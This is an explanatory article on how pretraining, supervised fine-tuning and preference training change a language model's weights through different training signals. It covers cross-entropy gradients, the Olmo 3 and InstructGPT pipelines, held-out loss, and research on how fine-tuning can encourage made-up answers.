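# How pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF train the same weights with different signals

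## The weights, the gradient step and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers usually train one in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues by training the model to reproduce reference answers to prompts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it towards the kind of answer that people prefer when they compare two.

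Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF all change the same numbers, the model's weights (or parameters). A mid-sized open model has about seven billion weights, and each stage of training makes a long series of small changes to them. The stages differ in their training signal, which is the information that determines the direction and size of each change. Although a web page, a reference answer and a person's choice between two answers are very different kinds of information, the same procedure can use them all.

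### From text to probabilities

A fixed program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. Each token has an entry in a vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one real number for every entry. That number is the token's logit, a raw score with no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_\theta(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

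Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The exponential makes each score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the total is fixed, a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

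*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a network predicts the word after "So long and thanks for". The network assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The logit of "all" is therefore about 0.29 higher than that of "the", because $e^{0.29}$ is roughly 0.44/0.33. To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again. After "all", the network in the example assigns "the" a probability of 0.77, so the chance of generating "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

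For longer answers the product soon becomes tiny. An answer of 500 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-151}$, which the number formats common in neural networks round to zero. Practitioners therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

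where $y_{<t}$ means the answer's tokens before position $t$. The 500-token answer now has a log-probability of about −347, an ordinary number. Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, a set of slides for a course on training language models, adds a second reason: sums are easier to differentiate than products. Pretraining, SFT and preference training all act on this quantity, each by raising the log-probability of some texts at the expense of others.

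A separate rule picks each token from the model's distribution. A program can always take the most probable token, or it can divide the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax and then sample. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. Training changes the weights, but picking tokens and prompting do not. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even a prompt full of worked examples changes only the context and the activations (the intermediate values inside the network).

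### The gradient step

Training needs a loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly by the standard of the current stage. In pretraining, the loss at one position is minus the log-probability of the token that came next. If the text in the example above continues with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", to which the network gave a low probability, the loss is 2.53. Other stages use other losses, but each is a single number for a batch of examples.

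The loss depends on the weights through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple functions. Backpropagation works along this chain in reverse, from the loss towards the input. With the chain rule of calculus it finds, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. The full list of these rates is the gradient, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, and one backward pass gives all seven billion entries. An optimizer, the routine that applies the change, then moves every weight against its own entry:

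$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. If a weight is 0.5, its gradient entry is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step moves the weight to 0.48 and lowers the loss by about 0.04. This estimate of the change in loss holds only for small moves, so training takes many short steps instead of a few long ones.

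Developers mostly use AdamW or a variant of it. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. As a result, a weight tends to move by at most about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, whether its raw gradient is large or small. The learning rate is therefore a rough guide to how much a stage can change the weights, but thousands of steps in conflicting directions largely cancel out.

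This loop stays the same at every stage of training. According to Lambert, pretraining and fine-tuning use the same optimizer but differ in their data and its source, how developers batch it, and which tokens count towards the loss.

### Policies, checkpoints and the distance between two models

Work on preferences borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts and receives a score. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. A language model is therefore a policy, written $\pi_\theta$. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each action only adds that token to the text. The term is useful once the model's own output becomes training material.

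A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Developers often save the optimizer's running averages with it so that training can resume where it left off. In RLHF, they usually also keep a frozen checkpoint from before the preference stage, called the reference model, and training penalises the policy for moving too far from it.

"Too far" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

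$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a question allows only the answers "yes" and "no". Distribution $p$ gives each a half, while $q$ gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

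The order matters more as the distributions grow apart. If $q$ gives "no" a probability of only 0.001, the first figure rises to 2.76 and the second only to 0.69. The first is an average over what $p$ produces, and half the time $p$ produces "no", which has almost no probability under $q$. The second is an average over what $q$ produces, which is almost always "yes", and $p$ gives that answer a probability of 0.5. As $q$'s probability of "no" approaches zero, the first figure grows without limit, while the second never exceeds log 2.

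Developers can't compute the sum for whole answers because there are too many possible texts, so they estimate it. They sample answers from the policy, subtract the reference model's log-probability of each answer from the policy's, and average the differences. With a small sample, the estimate can be negative, although the true value never is.

### One model from start to finish

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of every stage, so readers can follow one model through all of its training. The table traces Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which has seven billion weights and answers without writing out its reasoning first.

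| Stage | Data | Quantity | Loss | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific PDFs, code and similar text | 5.93 trillion tokens | Next-token prediction | $3\times10^{-4}$ at its peak, falling to $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| Midtraining | The best pretraining text, plus maths, code, question-and-answer and instruction data | 100 billion tokens | Next-token prediction | $2.07\times10^{-4}$, falling to 0 |
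| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens | Next-token prediction | $2.07\times10^{-4}$, falling to 0 |
| SFT with reasoning | Prompts with reasoning and answers, mostly from other models | 45.4 billion tokens | Next-token prediction, on the answer only | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| SFT for direct answers | Prompts with direct answers, and examples of tool use | 3.4 billion tokens | Next-token prediction, on the answer only | $8\times10^{-5}$ |
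| Preference stage | Pairs of answers, one better and one worse | 260,000 pairs | DPO | $1\times10^{-6}$, with linear decay |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers a program or an AI judge scores | A pool of about 172,000 prompts | Policy gradient | $1\times10^{-6}$, constant |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, without the separate reward model that classic RLHF trains to score answers. The policy-gradient loss in the last row raises the log-probability of sampled answers that scored above their group's average and lowers that of the others.

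Each pretraining batch held 4,194,304 tokens, in 512 sequences of 8,192, which works out to about 1.4 million gradient steps over the whole run. The later stages were much shorter. The SFT for direct answers used batches of about a million tokens, so it took about 3,400 steps. The preference stage used batches of 128 pairs and took about 2,000 steps. Reinforcement learning ran for 450 training steps, each on 64 prompts with eight sampled answers per prompt, and its learning rate was 300 times smaller than the pretraining peak.

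Each stage in the table starts from the checkpoint produced by the stage above it. The layers and their sizes stay the same, apart from a few special tokens that the team added to the vocabulary for tool calls. Training also uses other networks, such as a reference model or a judge, but these are separate from the policy, and users never interact with them.

The weights a training stage starts from affect its result. Ettinger and colleagues included a stage of SFT with reasoning in training a model that does not show its reasoning. When they tested an intermediate version, it averaged 47.8 over ten benchmarks with the reasoning stage first and 44.5 without it. The finished checkpoints gave short answers with no trace of the reasoning format, so the later stage had changed the model's behaviour while still building on what the reasoning stage left in the weights.

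Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a smaller model from the previous generation, starting from the released checkpoint and its stored optimizer state. They took 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair went into the training data. The control was the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order except for the swapped passages. For documents new to the model, a single exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token, or about 2% in probability. Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the full official sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, after which 89% of the average effect remained.

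The trace that survived three further kinds of training is faint, but it would be hard to explain if those stages had completely overwritten the earlier weights. Midtraining itself seems to have weakened such traces more. Documents introduced in the first 4,000 of its nearly 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. That figure is measured against a momentary peak and the earlier percentage against the end of a stage, so the gap between them probably overstates the contrast. The experiment also covers only one small model.

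Olmo 3 differs from RLHF in that people did not choose between the answers in its preference pairs. For many pairs, the team took the better answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the worse one from a very small model of the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. For others, a GPT model judged the answers. The reinforcement learning used automatic checks for maths, code and instruction following, and an AI judge for general chat. Olmo 3 is therefore good evidence for how the stages fit together and how large they are, but weaker evidence for how human preferences change a model.

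### How three stages became many

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made RLHF famous with a simpler pipeline, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors also ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its outputs. Although the amount of new data was tiny compared with pretraining, the contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

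Developers have since added other stages, including midtraining, which comes between pretraining and SFT and blurs the line between them. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in their midtraining data, so a model can train on prompts and answers before SFT begins.

At the other end came reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces its rise through two recipes. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then ended with RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 made RLVR central. Its developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores levelled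 off, built roughly 800,000 new SFT examples largely from the output of that run, and ended with a round that combined automatic checks with reward models for general preferences. Human preference, which had been the main focus in 2022, was now only one part of a late stage.

In 2026 the single line of checkpoints began to branch. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced a recipe that starts with general SFT, then trains separate specialist models for different subjects, and finally combines them through distillation, in which one model learns from the output probabilities of another. In this version, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the final model writes the text and the specialists supply the training signal. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten each. Lambert notes that laboratories are far from unanimous about the method,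 and GLM-5's recipe, for example, has three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

The balance of effort among the stages has also shifted. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days, including roughly 47 for pretraining, midtraining and the long-context stage. The largest companies now divide their computing quite differently. Lambert (2026), in the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. In that estimate, which uses projections for the most recent quarters, pretraining fell from 67% of computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining rose from 5% to 55%. The Olmo 3 table therefore shows the order of the stages well but is a poor guide to how a frontier laboratory divides its computing.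 Much of the computing in reinforcement learning also goes into producing answers rather than changing weights. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much computing for generation as for training.

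## Learning from given text: the next token and the reference answer

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss. Both adjust the weights according to how well the model predicts the next token in an existing text. They differ in where the text comes from and which of its tokens count toward the loss.

### Cross-entropy and its gradient

When the actual next token is $y$, the next-token loss with the softmax written out is

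$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid \text{context}) = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy between a target distribution $q$ and a prediction $p$ is $-\sum_v q_v \log p_v$. A text has only one continuation at each position, so the target is "one-hot", with probability one on the token that came next and zero on everything else. This leaves only that token's term in the sum.

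The gradient on the logits takes one line of calculus. The first part of the loss, $-z_y$, contributes −1 to the derivative if $v$ is the token that came next, and nothing otherwise. The derivative of the second part is $e^{z_v}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the predicted probability $p_v$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

or predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. For the four words that might follow "So long and thanks for", treated here as the whole vocabulary, the gradient looks like this:

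| Next token | Predicted probability | Gradient if the text continues with "all" | Gradient if it continues with "that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.56 | +0.44 |
| the | 0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| your | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| that | 0.08 | +0.08 | −0.92 |

The step goes against the gradient, so a negative entry raises a logit and a positive one lowers it. Each column adds up to zero. The lower the probability the model gave the actual token, the larger the gradient on that token's logit. Its size is 0.92 for "that", 0.56 for "all", and only 0.01 for a token that already had a probability of 0.99.

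Training doesn't set the logits directly. Backpropagation multiplies each of these errors by the rate at which the weights affect that logit, and adds up the results:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_v \left(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]\right) \nabla_\theta z_v$$

All contexts share the same weights, so a step taken on one sentence also changes the predictions for others. When the same context occurs many times with different continuations, their gradients partly cancel. If "all" follows in seven cases out of ten, the average gradient on its logit is $p - 0.7$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to "all". The average gradient is therefore zero when $p = 0.7$.

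Every position in a text supplies a target of this kind. If each word is one token, the sentence "I really like chocolate" gives three: "really" after "I", "like" after "I really", and "chocolate" after "I really like". The network's design prevents each position from using later tokens, so a single pass over the text produces all the predictions. One of Olmo 3's pretraining batches therefore contains about 4.2 million prediction problems, none of which anyone had to label. The context is always the real text, even where the model would have written something else, so this training never shows how errors build up when a model continues its own writing.

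### Only what came next

The formula contains no term for whether a text is good. Training raises the log-probability of a careful encyclopedia article and a page of spam by the same rule, and a misspelled word is as valid a target as the correct spelling. Tokens don't lose probability for being bad, either. In the table, "the" loses some because the model gave it a high probability and the text continued differently, though a good sentence could have begun that way. Ordinary pretraining cannot mark a text as one to avoid, so developers can only include it, which makes it more likely, or leave it out.

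Developers filter out bad pages, repeat good sources and save the best material for midtraining, but these choices affect only which tokens enter the batch.

A pretrained model can learn the difference between good and bad writing, because the next token in a forum post full of mistakes is likely to differ from the next token in a proof. But it learns to continue both kinds of text, and when the context fits both, training has given it no reason to choose the one a user would want. A lecture from Linköping University reproduces OpenAI's standard example, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 continued with similar requests, including one to explain evolution to a six-year-old, while InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon and took pictures. GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction of web text, because some web pages contain lists of exercises. For this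 reason, Ouyang and colleagues called the language-modelling objective "misaligned" with following a user's instructions.

### Held-out loss in frontier models

Developers measure pretraining by averaging the same loss over text held out of the training data. This average is also called log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Its exponential, the perplexity, is easier to picture. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

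The largest laboratories rarely publish such figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the held-out loss of the company's base models (models after pretraining only) since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also proposed held-out loss as a shared standard for comparing developers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published points in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at first and then by about 17% a year.

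The curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which changes what "per token" means, and that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One objection is that newer models train on more code, which gives them an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, offers some evidence that this matters little. He measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, and the three rankings of the models agreed closely.

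Even a perfect measurement of this loss would leave out a large part of what training does. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki with his own company's curve, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the exchange, lists some of OpenAI's figures beside a capability index that Anthropic uses:

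| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts the test text better than o3 but scores lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

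To estimate how common this is, Ivanov fitted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as a linear function of their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the best open-weight models' overall gain of 13.3 points a year. All 19 models in the fit were reasoning models, whose later training usually relies heavily on automatically checked answers, so the gain can't be attributed to human preferences or to SFT in particular. The data show that a good next-token predictor and a good problem solver can be different models, although pretraining loss tracks ability well over longer periods.

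Ivanov illustrates why with a thought experiment. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it assigns that letter a probability of zero.

### What supervised fine-tuning changes

SFT keeps the loss and changes the text, which now consists of a prompt followed by an answer that someone has chosen. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, write the standard objective as an average of per-token losses:

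$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{\sum_t m_t \, \ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the cross-entropy loss at token $t$, and $m_t$ is a mask, equal to one for tokens included in the loss and zero for the rest. Developers usually set the mask to zero on the prompt. If a prompt has 40 tokens and its answer 60, the example supplies 60 targets instead of about 100. The model still takes the prompt as input, and the gradient of the answer's loss passes back through the network's computations on the prompt, so the model learns to respond to prompts without being trained to write them.

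Masking the prompt out of the loss is a design choice, and sometimes the wrong one. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found that leaving the prompt in the loss helped most when the prompts were long and the answers short, or when there were few examples. Training on the prompt tokens as well seems to limit overfitting when there are so few answer tokens to learn from.

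SFT also uses far less data than pretraining. The Linköping lecture describes pretraining on billions of words of low-quality raw text, which takes months on thousands of processors, and SFT on 10,000 to 100,000 "ideal dialogues", which takes days on at most a hundred. By 2026 those figures were far too small for a leading recipe, but SFT data is still a small fraction of pretraining data. Olmo 3 7B Instruct's two SFT stages together used less than 1% as many tokens as its pretraining. Developers often train on an SFT dataset several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch.

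At each answer token, the gradient is still the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. Unlike a random web page, the answer was chosen because someone judged it to be good, but that judgement affects training only through the selection of the data. An excellent answer and a barely acceptable one produce the same kind of gradient, and the loss contains no information about how much better the chosen answer was than the alternatives or which of its sentences made it better.

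### InstructGPT's demonstrations

The demonstration stage of InstructGPT shows that this loss can get worse while human ratings improve. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs. The loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after one epoch and then rose, which is normally the sign to stop. They continued because later checkpoints scored higher with their reward model and with human raters. They chose the final checkpoint by the reward model's score on held-out prompts rather than by the loss.

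The loss on held-out demonstrations can worsen while the model's answers improve, because each demonstration is only one of many possible answers. Suppose a prompt has two equally good openings, A and B, and contractors use each half the time. An early checkpoint gives A and B probabilities of 0.45 each and leaves 0.10 for bad openings. Its loss is 0.80 whichever one the contractor wrote. After more epochs, the model gives A 0.98, B 0.01 and bad openings 0.01. Its loss is now 0.02 when the demonstration begins with A and 4.6 when it begins with B, an average of 2.3. The loss has almost tripled, but the model now opens badly once in a hundred attempts instead of once in ten. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the real cause may be more complicated, but the example shows that their two measurements are compatible.

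In *LIMA*, an experiment with only 1,000 demonstrations, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) also found that perplexity on held-out answers did not correlate with the quality of what the model wrote. They therefore picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

The content of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. About 57% of these prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Only about 18% were for classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets because a program can grade them.

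### One reference among many good answers

The term "reference answer" fits an arithmetic problem better than a request for a poem. When a prompt has several good answers, the loss treats any that are missing from the dataset the same way it treats mistakes.

Take a request for a cat's name, and suppose that each name is one token. The model gives Luna and Pepper 0.30 each, Miso 0.20, Milo 0.15 and Invoice 0.05. The reference answer is Miso. If a step of length one acted directly on the logits, the probabilities would change as follows:

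| Answer | Before | Gradient | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miso (reference) | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.42 | +109% |
| Luna | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.21 | −31% |
| Pepper | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.21 | −31% |
| Milo | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.12 | −19% |
| Invoice | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.04 | −11% |

Every good name except the one shown becomes less likely. The two names the model favoured lose the largest share of their probability and Invoice loses the smallest, because the downward push on each alternative equals its current probability. If the step were repeated indefinitely on this example alone, the probabilities of Luna, Pepper and Milo would fall to zero along with that of Invoice.

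Real fine-tuning is milder than that. The steps change shared weights, so training on one short, pleasant name can also make similar ones more likely, and other prompts in the data have other answers. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that SFT at first also raised the probability of rephrasings of the reference answer. When another good answer begins with the same words as the reference, training makes those shared words more likely too. Even if a step acts on the logits alone, an unlikely token can gain a little probability when a dominant one loses a lot. But any probability the reference gains must come from the other answers taken together, and the loss function does not distinguish the good ones from the bad.

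Several recent methods try to soften this by weighting each token of the reference separately. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which came from interpreting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning, multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives it, so surprising tokens count for less. Gu and colleagues object that a surprising token may be either an arbitrary difference in wording or what the example should teach, and that the model's probability alone isn't enough to determine which.

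Their alternative measures how much the prompt helps to predict each token. A frozen copy of the model predicts the token twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and sees the earlier part of the answer both times. If the probability is 0.6 with the prompt and 0.1 without it, the prompt reduces the token's surprise by $\log(0.6/0.1) \approx 1.79$ from an original $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$, which is a share of 0.78. A connecting word that follows from the rest of the sentence gets a share near zero. Training then changes the model more on tokens with a high share, while limiting how far it moves from the current policy.

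In tests with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, this weighting method did better than standard SFT and several other weighting schemes on mathematics and programming benchmarks, where the prompt determines much of the answer. When the prompt asks for a cat's name, it makes "Miso" more likely, but it does the same for "Luna". The method can therefore identify the name as the informative token, but it doesn't account for other names that would have been just as good.

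### Facts the model does not know

A true reference answer can still be wrong for a particular model. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg made this argument prominent in the spring of 2023. In a talk on truthfulness reported by The Decoder, Schulman said that a language model contains a kind of knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. He distinguished between made-up answers in which the model continues a pattern without expressing doubt or questioning a false premise, and those in which it guesses wrong. Goldberg had wondered why learning from demonstrations should not be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) concluded that for models like ChatGPT there is an argument that reinforcement learning is not only preferable but necessary.

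The argument has five steps:

1. Pretraining leaves the model with many facts in its weights and without many others, and with some internal indication of which are which.
2. A small amount of fine-tuning adds few facts. It mostly teaches the model how to use those it has.
3. The people who write demonstrations rely on what they know or can look up. They can't see what the model knows, so some of their answers state facts that it lacks.
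4. On such a question the loss falls when the model states the answer anyway. Since the model can't derive that answer from its weights, what carries over from one example to the next is the habit of giving a specific, confident answer.
5. The model then applies the habit to new questions whose answers it doesn't know, and makes something up.

The gradient illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a model is asked where an obscure painter was born. It gives probability 0.30 to starting with "I", as in "I don't know", and spreads the rest over hundreds of towns. The reference answer is Lyon, to which the model gave 0.04. The gradient pushes the logit of "Lyon" up by 0.96 and the logit of "I" down by 0.30, more than that of any wrong town. Other examples have different painters and towns, so the pushes on individual towns vary in direction, while the push on "I" is always down.

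Contractors can also make the reverse error, writing "I don't know" for a question that the model could have answered. The gradient then trains the model to withhold answers it could have given. The right demonstrations therefore differ from model to model. The problem gets worse when a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one that can answer more questions.

Pretraining probably teaches the same habit to some extent, since its texts are also full of facts the model doesn't know yet, and base models do invent things freely. But those texts come from millions of writers, some of whom express doubt, and the context often indicates how much the writer knows. SFT repeats one situation, in which a user asks and an assistant replies, and in many datasets the assistant nearly always knows the answer.

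Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this argument directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 a large set of factual questions many times, with varied prompts and sampling, and sorted the questions by how reliably it answered them. A fact counted as unknown if the model never produced it. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. As it learned them, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell roughly linearly with the number of unknown examples learned. Stopping training early, before the model had fitted most of the unknown examples, prevented most of this harm.

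This supports the argument, but with limits. The damage came from fitting the unknown facts, which took many epochs, so a brief fine-tuning run can include some of them with little harm. The experiment covered only one base model, and its questions called for short answers that left no room to express doubt. The result also casts some doubt on fine-tuning InstructGPT for 16 epochs. Human raters preferred the later checkpoints, but a rater who doesn't check every claim can prefer a fluent answer with an invented detail.

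In an experiment closer to ordinary use, described in *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to write biographies, using two kinds of demonstration. The model wrote one kind unaided and the other with access to retrieved documents, which made the text more accurate. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations written with retrieval nevertheless produced a less accurate model than fine-tuning on the unaided ones. The argument predicts this result, because the retrieved facts were often ones that the model didn't hold in its weights. The result is hard to explain if only the truth of a demonstration matters. Ren and Sutherland describe a related effect, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the reference answer to another.

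However, in InstructGPT's evaluation, the SFT model made things up less often than the one that also went through RLHF, as Huyen noted in *RLHF* (2023). The tasks required the model to use only information in the prompt, so they don't test how it handles facts stored in the weights. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that RLHF reduces invention by itself. Its effect depends on whether the people who compare answers notice inventions and mark them down.

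The main reply to Goldberg is that developers can test which questions the model answers correctly and fit the demonstrations to the results. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first tested the model on each training question, then added an expression of certainty to the reference answer if the model had been right and of uncertainty if it had been wrong. The fine-tuned models declined more of the questions that they would have got wrong, including on tasks outside the training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain why this works in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. As test questions became less familiar, the models' answers drifted towards the kind of reference answer that the fine-tuning set gave for its own unfamiliar questions, whether that was a confident guess or an admission of ignorance.

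Meta used the idea in a commercial-scale model, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The team took passages from the pretraining data, had the model write questions about them, sampled several answers to each question and checked the answers against the passages. When the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, the team added a refusal to the fine-tuning data.

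So the first half of the argument is well supported: demonstrations written without regard to what the model knows can teach it to make up answers. The conclusion that reinforcement learning is necessary does not follow, because SFT can teach the model not to make up answers when the demonstrations match what it knows. But matching them requires sampling and grading the model's answers, as reinforcement learning also does, and the labels go out of date as training changes what the model knows.

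### Does SFT teach mainly style?

*LIMA*, by Zhou and colleagues, goes further than the second step of that argument, that fine-tuning adds little knowledge. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with users. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, without a preference stage. Of these examples, 750 came from sources such as question-and-answer forums, and the team wrote the other 250. On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%. In tests on a smaller model, better and more varied examples improved results, but adding more examples from the same source did not.

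If SFT mostly selects a style, a base model should already be able to write nearly everything a fine-tuned one does. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by taking answers from Llama 2's chat model and checking how the base model ranked each token in the same context. About 78% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and about 92% were among its top three. Many of the rest were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety warnings. A prompt with three worked examples brought some base models close to their fine-tuned versions without changing the weights.

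The agreement is high partly because of the method. The base model predicted each token from the chat model's answer up to that point, so any earlier tokens it would not have chosen itself made its later predictions more likely to match. A few differing tokens can also change what an answer says, as a "not" or a digit can. The chat model had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the count measures their combined effect.

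*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) supports the hypothesis but weakens some of the evidence for it. The team fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models had closed little of the gap, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. SFT had copied ChatGPT's style well enough to mislead the raters, which makes human ratings, including LIMA's, weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

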